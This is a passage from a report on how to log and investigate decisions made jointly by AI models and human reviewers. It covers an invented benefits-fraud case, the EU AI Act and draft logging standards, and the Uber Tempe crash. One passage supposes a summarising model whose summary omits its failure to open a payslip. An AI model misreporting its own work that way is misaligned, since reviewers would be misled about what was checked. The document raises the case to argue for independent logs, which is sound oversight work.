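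The main drawback of asking for an unaided judgement on every case is the time it takes. If reading a file takes two and a half minutes, a caseworker who did nothing else could manage 24 cases an hour, not 60. Asking for an unaided judgement on a random tenth of cases would add 15 minutes to every 60 cases, reducing the pace to 48 an hour. The sample would show how the flags affect the office's caseworkers in general, but it would probably not include the claim that later went wrong. Caseworkers might also read more carefully when they notice the flag is missing, which would make their unaided judgement look better than it usually is.

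If the queue contains only flagged claims, a caseworker can infer the model's output even when the flag is hidden. To prevent this, the office would have to mix in some claims that the model did not flag, and pay for reviewing them. Caseworkers who record their own view before seeing the flag may also be reluctant to change it when the flag is correct, so this step can improve the record without improving every decision.

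### Reasons, sampling and safekeeping

Even a detailed format can allow a confirmation to be logged with almost no information about it. Solozobov's format requires anyone who overrides a model's output to be identified and to give a reason. If the office logs the caseworker's confirming click as "no override", the format requires neither, and the field for the time of the override must stay empty. The office can avoid this by logging the flag and the confirmation as two linked events and classifying the second as a human decision, which always requires an identified person and a reason. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) would require a named reviewer and a rationale for each "intervention", so an office using it would need to decide whether a confirmation counts as one.

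Caseworkers need time to write reasons for confirming flags, and nobody may ever read most of them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. The benefits office could ask a second caseworker to review some confirmed flags without telling them the first one's decision. That would probably reveal more than thousands of short explanations, although it wouldn't show why the first caseworker confirmed a particular flag.

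Solozobov proposes three levels of detail, with full records for high-stakes decisions and lighter ones where the volume is too great. Human review is slow enough that the lighter records are often unnecessary. A caseworker who handles 60 cases an hour for seven hours creates 420 records a day, which is not much data if the software stores the screen's layout once and only the changing values for each case. If the office kept full records for a random tenth of confirmations, about nine in ten wrongful suspensions would lack a full record. If it kept them only for suspensions, investigators would have no full records of rejected flags for comparison. Keeping full records for every flagged claim and a sample of the rest seems better.

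The office also has to protect the records from later changes. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* recommends a database that lets staff add entries but not alter or delete them. Solozobov adds a hash chain, in which each record contains a code computed from the previous record, so an altered record no longer matches the code in the next one. Corrections go into new records that refer to the original. Someone who controls the whole log could still alter a record and recompute all the later codes, so the office should regularly give the latest code to an outsider, such as its auditor.

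Beyond any legal minimum, how long the office keeps records should depend on how long a wrong suspension can go unnoticed. If claimants have a year to appeal, the office should not delete the input snapshots after six months. The office also needs an agreement that the provider will keep old versions of the model, because the entry "fraud model 3.2" is of little use for a rerun if that version no longer exists.

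### How records mislead

A file may stay open for ten minutes while the caseworker is away making coffee, so time on screen doesn't show that anyone read it. Very short times are more informative, since nobody reads a five-page file in 11 seconds. Even then, the investigator should check whether the caseworker had opened the same file the day before.

Written reasons can also fail to explain a decision. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give clear and specific reasons when they restrict a user's content. Brandes examined 25 of these statements, each from a different platform, and found that 18 had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. Under a stricter reading, the number was 24. The sample is small, and a language model coded the statements. Brandes checked the coding, but there was no independent human coder.

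Brandes treats text as generic if it would be equally true of any decision of the same type on that platform. In the benefits office, "Evidence consistent with fraud" is generic, while "The earnings record shows a full-time job, but the claim form says part-time" is specific and also lets an investigator see which document the caseworker relied on. The office could ask for one such fact per decision instead of a paragraph.

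A reader cannot tell whether reasons added later are honest recollections or rationalisations, so one of Brandes's automatic checks flags any record created more than 24 hours after the decision. But a timestamp can also be false, and a false record in the right format passes every check. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) similarly points out that tamper-evident logs can prove that nobody altered an entry but still not establish the fact that matters legally. An independent second record helps. For example, if the provider keeps its own log of the flags it sent, an investigator can compare it with the office's.

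A model's own account of its work has similar limits because it can omit failures. Suppose the benefits office adds a language model to summarise each claim, and the model cannot open a claimant's payslip. If the summary leaves this out, the caseworker may assume that the payslip contained nothing important. A log that records file requests independently of the model would show the failed request. The office should therefore store the summary as one of the model's outputs and use separate system logs to establish what the model did.

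### Staff privacy and the case against the reviewer

One objection to such detailed records is that they mainly provide evidence against the reviewer. The complete record includes how many seconds the caseworker spent and which document they didn't open, but not how long the manager spent considering the target of 60 cases an hour. Once the office has these figures, it may also want to use them to rank its staff.

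Some evidence supports this worry. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Capture*, surveyed 100 people who manage, build or use algorithmic systems about record-keeping in their organisations. Forty-seven said their organisation used records to monitor or improve staff performance, and one described an "Orwellian feeling". Twenty-three reported that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described colleagues changing large amounts of data to fit their performance targets and changing it back after audits. But 50 said record-keeping had changed their organisation for the better. The survey covered records about algorithmic systems in general, so it doesn't show how often employers use review logs to discipline staff.

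Good records can also clear people. Singh and colleagues say that the designers and operators of systems can use provenance to show that they acted properly, and the same applies to caseworkers. With the poor record, user 214 has only their own word that the screen hid the date and that they could not amend the earnings record. The complete record supports them on both points. It also shows that they left the payslip unopened, which may count against them, but an investigator should know that too.

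This reply works only if the record covers the office's choices as thoroughly as the caseworker's, and if the caseworker can see it. The objection fully applies to a log that contains only clicks and time spent. Even a balanced record needs limits on its use, and Chappidi and colleagues suggest that organisations adopt policies against using such records for worker surveillance. The office could replace names with codes and store the key separately, using it only for an investigation. It has little need for webcam images or individual keystrokes, which are far more intrusive and still would not prove that someone was paying attention. It could also let caseworkers add a note to any decision, such as "not enough time to check". If the office ignored dozens of these notes, they would be evidence about its managers' conduct.

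## What laws and logging standards require to be recorded

The invented benefits office could choose to keep a full decision record, but many organisations will keep only what they have to, so what an investigator finds depends heavily on the rules. Each rule is judged here by whether complying with it would produce records that separate the model's part in a wrong decision from the reviewer's. The EU's AI Act and the standards being written for it mostly fail this test because they concentrate on how the AI system behaved. Rules and formats that do cover the reviewer tend to focus on overrides, so they may not capture the caseworker's decision in the benefits case, which was to confirm the flag.

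### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including deciding whether people are eligible for public benefits and whether to reduce or revoke those benefits. The office's fraud model would probably be high-risk if the office were in the EU.

Article 12 covers logs, the records that software writes automatically as it runs. A high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, which reproduces the official text. The system must be able to record events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring in use. For most high-risk systems, the article doesn't list specific fields to record, and it doesn't mention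 the score, the reviewer or the reviewer's answer.

A reviewer's decisions could still count as relevant events under Article 12. If caseworkers reject 40% of a model's flags, or confirm every flag within seconds, something may be wrong, and an office that cannot see this cannot monitor the system properly. A cautious provider might therefore log each decision and how long it took. But Article 12 explicitly requires logs to identify the people who check results only for remote biometric identification. A provider that logs nothing about reviewers could argue that the legislators would have included other systems if they had wanted the requirement to cover them.

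The European Commission's *Article 14* requires human oversight but no record of it. The provider must supply the system in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse that output. A provider could largely meet this duty with a reject button, a clear screen and good training material. After a wrongful suspension, Article 14 would help an investigator decide whether the caseworker had the required power to reject the flag, but it doesn't require anyone to record whether the caseworker used that power.

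Two other articles set how long logs must be kept. Article 19, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces, applies to providers, and the European Commission's *Article 26* applies to deployers. Both must keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose. That period must be at least six months unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. An office whose claimants have a year to appeal could still argue that six months is appropriate, but the logs would be deleted before anyone tested that argument.

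A bigger problem is that the duty may not cover every relevant log. Article 26 applies to logs that the high-risk AI system generates automatically. Suppose the fraud model records its flag in its own log at 10:15:02, and the office's case-management software, which came from another supplier, records the caseworker's click at 10:42:18. The office must keep the first entry for at least six months, but the article doesn't clearly require it to keep the second. If the provider had supplied the review screen as part of the AI system, the duty might well cover both, so how much evidence survives about the reviewer could depend on how the office bought its software.

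Article 26 also requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Deployers that control the input data must ensure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative. The office would probably produce training plans, permission lists and data checks to show that it had complied. These would help an investigator establish what caseworkers in general could do, but not what happened to a particular claim.

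### The one logging rule that names the reviewer

Remote biometric identification means recognising people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. Article 12 requires that the logs of these systems at least be able to record when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input data that led to a match, and who verified the result. Article 14 adds that the deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

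Recording who reviewed a match is much better than recording no reviewer, but it is not much more informative than "approved by user 214". Suppose the system matches a traveller to the wrong person and two officers confirm the match. The log would show that the system produced the match and name both officers, but it wouldn't have to include the similarity score, how long either officer looked, or whether the second had already seen the first officer's answer. The word "separately" suggests that each officer should form their own view, but their names in the log don't show whether they did.

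The minimum also covers only inputs that led to a match. If the system misses someone it should have found, no officer receives a result to check, and the log doesn't have to contain the image. An investigator might then be unable to tell whether the camera produced a poor picture or the model misread a good one.

EU or national law can waive the two-person requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Article 12 defines who must be logged by referring to that requirement, so it is unclear whether the log must still name an officer who checks a match alone. Article 26 partly fills this gap for police searches of recorded material by requiring police to document each use in the relevant case file.

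### When the duties begin

None of these duties applies yet. Most would have started on 2 August 2026 under the original Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems (those in Annex III) and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The reasons in its preamble include delays in preparing the technical standards and setting up national authorities.

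If a high-risk system was in service before the relevant date, the Act applies only once the system's design changes significantly. However, if the system is intended for public authorities, its providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A benefits office that put its fraud model into service in 2026 and never changed it significantly could therefore run it until then without breaching Article 12.

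The amended Act also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 and Article 26. Those guidelines could settle in a single sentence whether a reviewer's confirmation is a relevant event.

### The draft logging standards

Article 12 has so little detail that what providers log depends largely on the technical standards that explain how to meet it. Once the EU cites a European standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a system following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Providers therefore have a strong reason to log what the standard specifies but little legal reason to log more.

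*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes how two draft standards fit together. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, provides the technical foundation. The European draft prEN 18229-1 builds on it and connects it to the AI Act.

Neither standard was final when Smith wrote in June 2026. ISO/IEC 24970 had just reached the final draft stage, the last before publication, and *Artificial intelligence* (2026), from the German standards institute DIN, still lists the German version as a project. The European draft went out to national standards bodies for comment on 28 May 2026, and *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the Serbian standards institute ISS, gives 27 July as the deadline. The catalogue entry for the draft itself, *AI trustworthiness framework* from the European standards body CEN, gives a publication date of 30 May 2027. If CEN keeps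 to that date, providers of stand-alone systems will have about six months to adopt the standard before the law applies.

The international draft is the more promising of the two for joint decisions. *EU AI Act* (2025), a clause-by-clause summary of the 2025 version by the German technology association VDE, lists three contexts that trigger logging: normal operation, automated monitoring, and human oversight, described as "interventions by users or operators". The human oversight trigger is not limited to biometrics, so it would apply to a benefits office.

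It is less certain how much the draft would capture in the benefits case. A caseworker who rejects a flag has clearly intervened, but one who confirms it has arguably just let the process continue, so a provider could follow the draft in good faith without logging the confirmation. The draft also has no fixed schema and asks for user identities only where privacy permits, so two compliant systems could leave very different evidence. The law firm DLA Piper similarly recommends recording and analysing overrides, which would not include the caseworker's confirmation.

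The European draft defines traceability as the ability to trace an AI system and its history, but a note narrows the term for Article 12. There, it means being able to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning, in enough detail for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

An investigator of the benefits case would need more than that. Suppose the log shows that fraud model 3.2 was running unaltered and that the office was using it to screen benefit claims, as the provider intended. The system would be traceable in the note's sense even if the log contained nothing about the caseworker. Like the poor record, such a log could also encourage a reader to blame the caseworker by default.

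The draft's definition of an event is more helpful because it includes an expected change that does not occur, so a provider could log that a caseworker confirmed a flag without opening the payslip. But the draft's examples are changes in sensor readings, accuracy, computing load, security status and data quality, and none of them involves a person reviewing an output. A provider who works from the examples would probably never think to log that the caseworker didn't open the payslip.

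CEN's draft also ties log retention to attribution. Providers must assess whether any possible harm they have identified is irreversible and, if so, keep the logs until that harm "can be identified and attributed". This suits investigations much better than a fixed six months, because some harms take years to discover. The draft counts economic interference with a person's fundamental rights as harm, so a wrongful suspension could qualify.

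Whether it is irreversible is harder to say. The invented office restored the payment after 19 days, which reversed the suspension, but if the claimant had lost their home in that time, the back payment would not have reversed that. The provider has to judge this in advance, from its own list of hazards, and may know little about how close claimants are to eviction. Keeping the logs longer, even for ten years, would show what the caseworker did only if they recorded the caseworker's clicks as well as the system's flags.

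The draft's only clause specifically about the people involved in review is in the part on remote biometric identification. The general clauses cover events that indicate hazards, substantial modifications, or matters the provider and deployer need to monitor, and a provider could log reviewers' decisions under these. A separate draft, prEN 18229-3, covers human oversight, and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists it as a project that began in May 2026. This split between logging and oversight follows the one between Articles 12 and 14, and the record of what a reviewer did could easily be left out of both documents.

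The European draft may still cover human review indirectly, because it lists ISO/IEC 24970 among the documents whose content, in whole or in part, forms part of its own requirements. If the final text adopts the international draft's human oversight trigger through this reference, compliant systems outside biometrics would have to log at least some of what reviewers do. It would be safer to state in the European standard itself that confirming an output counts as an event.

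### Two proposals with no official standing

Two individuals have published more detailed proposals as Internet-Drafts, the working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Internet-Drafts have no official standing and expire within six months, and the IETF says they should be cited only as work in progress. The two proposals are useful here mainly as examples of logs designed first around the AI system, with people added later.

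*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a record format for AI agents. Every record has 12 mandatory fields, including the time, the agent and its version, the type of action, the outcome, and whether the software wrote the record before, during or after the action. Optional fields identify the language model and store hashes of its input and output. The log must not contain the input and output themselves, so an office would have to keep copies elsewhere.

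The records form a hash chain, as in Solozobov's format:

hash stored in record *N* = SHA-256(record *N* − 1)

Before computing the hash with SHA-256, a standard method, the software puts the record into a fixed form so that identical content always produces the same hash. Sharif suggests storing a summary hash for each session in a separate system to guard against someone recomputing the whole chain. For agents with stronger identity checks, Sharif also recommends that a component other than the agent write the records.

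The format records human involvement in an optional field called "human_override", which applies when a person intervened in or overrode the agent's action. The field holds an identifier for that person, their reason and the action the agent would otherwise have taken. This is quite a good record of an override because it includes both the person's judgement and the agent's. However, the identifier can be a role instead of a pseudonym, and a role such as "caseworker" would not help an investigator find out who made the decision.

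The format records confirmations less well. Suppose the invented office replaces its fraud model with an agent that passes a suspicious claim to a caseworker and suspends the payment if the caseworker agrees. The log would contain an escalation record at 10:15 with the recipient, the reason and possibly a hash of what the agent sent. At 10:42 it would show the agent authorising and carrying out the suspension. The format has no action type for the caseworker's agreement between those steps. An investigator could infer from the suspension that someone agreed, but might not learn who, when they opened the case or whether they gave a reason.

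The log could also mislead a reader who doesn't know the format. Sharif's worked example, a £500 transfer, includes a decision labelled "approve". The agent made that decision itself, with a confidence of 0.97, and no person appears in the example.

Sharif presents the override field as the way to meet the AI Act's duty to record who verified a biometric match. But officers who confirm a match have not overridden anything, so unless a developer reads "intervened" broadly, the log would leave out the people whom Article 12 requires it to identify. An office should add its own field for confirmations.

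The second proposal, *Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)* (Kamimura, 2026), is broader. It sets out requirements for logs that outsiders can check without trusting whoever runs the system, and leaves the choice of log fields to later "profiles" for particular sectors. The framework has three layers. The integrity layer protects the records from alteration. The provenance layer covers which system made a decision, the data behind it, the circumstances and the output. The accountability layer marks the boundaries of responsibility between organisations.

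Kamimura's integrity layer combines hash chaining with a Merkle tree, which hashes records in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash, the root, represents the whole log. To show that a record is in the log, the office supplies the record and the few other hashes needed to recompute the root. For the 420 decisions a caseworker might make in a day, nine hashes are enough, because 2<sup>9</sup> is 512. A second kind of proof shows that today's log is yesterday's with new entries added and nothing removed. Here too, the office would regularly deposit the latest root hash somewhere outside its control.

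Kamimura describes this as proving completeness, but it does so only for what entered the log. If the office never logged the caseworker's click, every proof still succeeds because no logged entry is missing. The framework excludes real-time approval workflows and mainly identifies AI systems and models as actors. It would be more useful for separating the model's role from the data's. By binding each input to its source, it could show that the outdated earnings record came from the tax authority, not the office. Kamimura mentions a possible future profile for public administration, which could add the reviewer.

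Both proposals also misstate the law. Kamimura lists tamper-evident storage and the logging of overrides "with attribution" among the requirements of Article 12, which contains neither, apart from a rule on naming biometric verifiers. Sharif says ISO/IEC 24970 covers life-cycle processes and prEN 18229-1 covers transparency, but both standards are about logging. Both proposals say the logging duties begin in August 2026. An office that relied on these summaries might wrongly assume that its supplier already had to log the decisions of the office's caseworkers.

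### Colorado and vehicle data recorders

In the United States, Colorado's SB 26-189 also includes a record-keeping duty. Under any such duty, policies, notices and test results may be enough to show that an organisation followed the law in general, but an investigator needs entries about the individual decision to distinguish the model's contribution from the reviewer's.

Road vehicles have more mature recording rules. Kamimura points to UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, as a source of requirements for reconstructing incidents. Vehicles approved under it must carry a recorder that stores when the automated system was switched on or off, when the driver overrode it by steering, braking or accelerating, and when it asked the driver to take over, along with the reason. After a crash, an investigator can therefore start by establishing whether the driver or the system was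 in control.

This works well because the driver and the system mostly take turns. In the benefits office, the model and the caseworker both contribute to the same decision, so no single moment separates their contributions. These entries also don't show whether the driver understood a request to take over, just as a click doesn't show whether a caseworker read the file.

The office could still copy the regulation's method, which is to specify in advance which events must be recorded, instead of leaving that to each manufacturer, and to time the human's and the system's actions by the same clock. Recording when the system flagged a case, when the caseworker opened it and when the caseworker clicked is no harder than recording when a driver brakes.

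### How the rules compare with a full decision record

In the table, "open" means that the instrument does not clearly require the item but leaves room for an organisation to record it.

| Field | AI Act, most high-risk systems | AI Act, remote biometric identification | ISO/IEC 24970 (draft) | prEN 18229-1 (draft) | Sharif's format | Kamimura's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input snapshot | Open | Only inputs that led to a match | Open | Open outside biometrics | Optional hash | Data behind the decision and its source |
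| Model and prompt version | Open | Open | Component identifiers | Enough to verify the marketed version | Agent version required; model optional | System or model identified |
| Output and score | Open | Match; score open | Open | Open | Optional hash and confidence | Output; score open |
| Screen as shown | Open | Open | Open | Open | Optional hash of what the agent passed on | Open |
| Evidence opened | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
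| Unaided judgement | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Time spent on review | Open | Period of system use only | Timestamps of logged events | Open | Timestamps of the agent's actions | Open |
| Reviewer's action | Open | Names of those who verified | Interventions; confirmations unclear | Specific clause for biometrics only | Overrides; no field for plain approval | Approval workflows out of scope |
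| Reviewer's reason | Open | Open | Open | Open | Overrides only | Open |
| Reviewer's authority | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Later correction | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Separates model from reviewer? | No | Partly | Possibly, for overrides | Not by itself | For overrides | No, but can help separate model from data |

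## Rebuilding the sequence of events after a harm

No logging rule guarantees a full record of a decision, so an investigator usually has to reconstruct it from several incomplete records. The work goes best when the investigator first preserves the evidence, then converts all timestamps to one clock, then builds a timeline of the information the system and the reviewer each had and what each did, and then marks the last moment at which each could have prevented the harm. Replaying the decision with something changed is worthwhile only after these steps, because a replay built on a wrong timeline may give the system or the reviewer information they didn't have at the time.

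### Preserving evidence and fixing one clock

The invented benefits office discovers its mistake 19 days after it suspended the payment. Staff should copy the old earnings record, then correct it and pay the claimant at once. The investigator should also tell the office and the provider to stop routine deletion, and ask the provider to keep fraud model 3.2 available. The hourly target, the review rules and the caseworker's permissions need copying too, because managers may change them as soon as they hear about the case.

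The caseworker's memory probably changes faster than any file, so the investigator should record the caseworker's account before showing them the logs. Afterwards, nobody can tell which details the caseworker remembered and which they read in the logs.

Clocks in different systems often disagree. An office clock that runs 30 seconds ahead of the provider's hardly affects the 27 minutes the flag spent in the queue. It could matter a great deal if a colleague corrected the earnings record at about 10:42, because the investigator could not be sure whether the correction came before or after the click. To measure the error, the investigator can look for events that both systems logged, such as the provider sending a flag and the office receiving it. The gap between the two entries includes both the clock error and the transmission delay. The delay varies from flag to flag while the clock error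 stays roughly constant, so the smallest gap gives the best estimate. A duration measured within one system, such as the caseworker's 11 seconds, is still reliable when that system's clock is set wrong.

### What each side knew, and when

A useful timeline has separate columns for what the system had and what the reviewer had seen. For the invented case it might look like this:

| Time | Event | What the model had | What the caseworker had seen |
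|---|---|---|---|
| 10:15:02 | Model flags the claim | Earnings record last updated 14 months earlier | Nothing; the claim joins the queue |
| 10:42:07 | Caseworker opens the case | No new data | Red warning; earnings figure without its date |
| 10:42:18 | Caseworker confirms the flag | No new data | The same; payslip available but unopened |
| 10:42:19 | Software suspends the payment | Caseworker's confirmation | The next case |
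| Three days later | Payment date passes | No new data | No further sight of the claim |
| Day 19 | Office restores the payment | Model not involved | No further sight of the claim |

The caseworker's last chance to stop the suspension came at 10:42:18. But the claimant lost no money until the payment date, so anyone who could reverse a suspension had three more days to do so. A supervisor or someone on the telephone desk might have had that power, but neither appears in the decision record.

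The last moment when an action would have worked may also differ from the last moment when the person had a reason to take it. The caseworker could have rejected the flag until they clicked, but they had less reason to if the screen hid the record's age. An investigator should mark both moments.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated driving system was controlling the vehicle, a Volvo SUV. An operator employed by Uber sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), using the vehicle's data and cameras, interviews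 and the operator's phone records.

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not detected Herzberg | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as "other", an unknown object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternates between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, at first not in the SUV's path | Looking down |
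| 1.5 | "Other" again, partly in the SUV's lane; plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the SUV's path; recognises an emergency and holds back braking | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Takes the steering wheel, at 39 mph |

Even with this much data, a slight communication delay left it unclear whether the slowdown began before the operator took the wheel.

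The system detected Herzberg early but never correctly predicted her path. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded the record of her earlier positions. It therefore treated a person walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, and predicted that each would stay still or travel along its own lane. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

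By the time Uber's automated driving system recognised the emergency, avoiding the pedestrian would have required harder braking than Uber allowed it to use. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any such braking, because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. The pause gave the operator time to take over, but the system sounded no alert when the pause began. Uber had also designed the system not to brake fully after the pause if doing so would only soften a collision rather than prevent it. The first warning therefore came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to help.

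The operator told investigators that she had been using the tablet staff used to interact with the system. The tablet's log showed no input from her in the last 19 minutes of the trip. A streaming service's records showed that her account was playing a television show throughout, and the inward-facing camera showed her looking down for 34% of the time the SUV was moving. Together, these independent records are much stronger evidence against her recollection than any single log would be.

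To find the operator's last chance to prevent the crash, the NTSB asked when an attentive driver would have noticed Herzberg. It counted from 3.9 seconds before impact, when the SUV reached the straight. The system had detected her at 5.6 seconds, but the road was still curving then, and drivers in a curve seldom look beyond their own lane. Full braking as late as about two seconds before impact would have stopped the SUV in time.

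That estimate looks cautious. Police found that the SUV could decelerate at 0.92 g on that road. Its stopping distance from 44 mph (19.7 metres per second) would be:

*v*² / 2*a* = 19.7² / (2 × 9.0) ≈ 21.5 metres

At that speed the SUV covers 21.5 metres in about 1.1 seconds. Brakes take time to reach full force, so the true limit is probably between one and two seconds. The operator looked up about one second before impact and still had to react, so she was too late on either estimate.

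Uber's last chances to prevent the crash came much earlier. In the autumn of 2017 it cut the number of people in each test vehicle from two to one. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules. The company had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was safety.

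The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and failure to guard against their complacency as contributing factors, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The board doesn't assign fault or liability, and US law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages.

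The courts never examined most of this. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. In March 2019, eight months before the board adopted its report, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. A grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, so no jury weighed her conduct against the company's. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

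### What a systems-based method adds

A timeline gives more prominence to causes that happen at a particular moment, such as the operator's glance, than to those that don't, such as a missing safety plan. Safety researchers have developed methods to address this, and two of the best known are AcciMap and CAST.

AcciMap comes from the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen. The investigator draws the contributing factors on a chart with levels running from government down to physical equipment, and uses arrows to show which factors led to which. Using a simplified set of levels, the Tempe findings and the invented benefits case would fit like this:

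| Level | Tempe | Benefits office (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Government and regulators | No safety review before testing in Arizona | Political pressure to reduce fraud |
| Senior management | One operator per vehicle; no safety division | Target of 60 cases an hour |
| Supervision | Camera recordings rarely watched | Managers see speed but not wrong suspensions |
| People and software | System misclassifies Herzberg; operator looks at phone | Model raises flag; caseworker confirms it |
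| Equipment and surroundings | Volvo's automatic braking switched off; night | Outdated record; screen without its date |

The American engineer Nancy Leveson developed CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), which treats an accident as a failure of control. For every person, organisation or program that was supposed to keep the process safe, the investigator asks what it controlled, what feedback it received, and why its actions seemed sensible at the time.

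Asking these questions about Tempe reveals a failure in how the software and the operator interacted, which is easy to miss in the timeline. The software delayed braking because its design relied on an attentive operator to step in. The operator, after 73 automated trips on the same route, may have assumed that the software would cope. The software did not measure her attention, and she heard no alert when the delay began, so there was no feedback to correct either assumption. Uber could have found the problem by watching its own recordings.

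Managers in the benefits office might see each caseworker's hourly total every day but learn of a wrong suspension only if a claimant appeals, so the target would appear to be working. Chiodo and colleagues' five categories of failure classify such faults, while CAST shows how one fault sustains another.

Neither method establishes how much each factor mattered, or whether the harm would have happened without it. That takes a separate causal test. Analysts can also always add another factor to an AcciMap. Arizona's weak oversight belongs on the chart, but it's hard to show that a permit application would have kept the operator watching the road.

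These methods have had little use with AI so far. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as nascent. One of its few examples is work by Mylius (2024), who used language models to suggest possible causes from incident reports and arranged them in fault trees, diagrams that trace a harm back to the combinations of faults that could have produced it. These suggestions can only be as good as the reports, so an investigator would still need to check them against logs.

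### Rerunning the model

After establishing the timeline, an investigator can rerun the model with one input changed. In the invented case, the obvious change is to replace the outdated earnings record with a current one.

The first rerun should use the stored inputs unchanged. If fraud model 3.2 again produces a score of 0.83, the setup probably matches the original. If replacing the outdated record with a current one then lowers the score to 0.31, below the office's threshold of 0.80, the outdated record caused the model to flag the claim. One run of each test is enough if the model always gives the same score for the same input.

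A language model often doesn't, because it picks its words partly at random. Ten unchanged reruns might produce nine flags, and ten with the current record two. The difference of 70 percentage points is good evidence that the record mattered. But even a result of no flags in ten runs leaves considerable doubt about how often the model would flag the claim. If a model produces no flags in *n* independent runs, the 95% upper limit on its true rate of flagging is:

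1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

This gives 26% for ten runs and about 5% for 60.

Changes in the model can also spoil a replay. If the provider has updated the model while keeping its name, every rerun tests the new version, so adding more runs doesn't help. Live data causes a similar problem. If the model looks up earnings in a tax authority's database and the record has since been corrected, a rerun will raise no flag, and someone might wrongly conclude that the original flag was a random error. The rerun therefore needs to use the input snapshot from the decision record.

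One of the two software replays in the Tempe investigation was Volvo's simulation of how its automatic emergency braking would have performed. Uber had disabled that braking during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Nobody knew exactly how Herzberg would have moved, so Volvo simulated 20 variations of her path and speed. The SUV avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result, but Thatcham Research, a British research centre, got broadly similar results with a real car and a moving dummy.

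Uber reran the crash with its software from September 2018, which identified a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. This shows that better software could have prevented the crash, but not which improvement would have prevented it, because Uber had changed several things at once.

### Giving the same screen to fresh reviewers

Investigators cannot retest the original caseworker, who now knows that the claim was honest. The closest substitute is to show the same screen to other caseworkers who don't know what happened. They should have similar training and the same hourly target, and should see the case among many others, since a case shown alone invites suspicion. If 34 of 40 confirm the flag, the best estimate is that 85% of such caseworkers would have done so, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 71% to 93%. This is evidence about how the work was set up more than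 about the original caseworker.

Hindsight can subtly bias such a test. Four days after the Tempe crash, a police officer drove the SUV towards the site at 5 mph and could see a colleague standing in for Herzberg from 637 feet away, but the officer knew someone would be there. The test showed that a person was visible from that distance. It did not show when an unsuspecting driver at 45 mph would have noticed one. Showing volunteers the dashcam video would have had the opposite problem, making Herzberg seem harder to see than she was. She appears in it only about two seconds before impact, and NTSB investigators who visited the road at night could see considerably more than the camera had recorded. A saved screen reproduces what a caseworker saw much more closely, provided that it includes what they could have opened.

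A medical study offers a good model for controlling what a replay reveals. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replayed 300 patient cases to AI systems in stages, releasing each piece of evidence only when clinicians could have known it. If the timing of an item in the hospital notes was uncertain, they released it at the latest plausible date, so that a mistake would withhold information rather than reveal it too early. They also removed the original doctors' opinions. An investigator replaying the benefits file could likewise leave out the later correction and any comments colleagues added afterwards.

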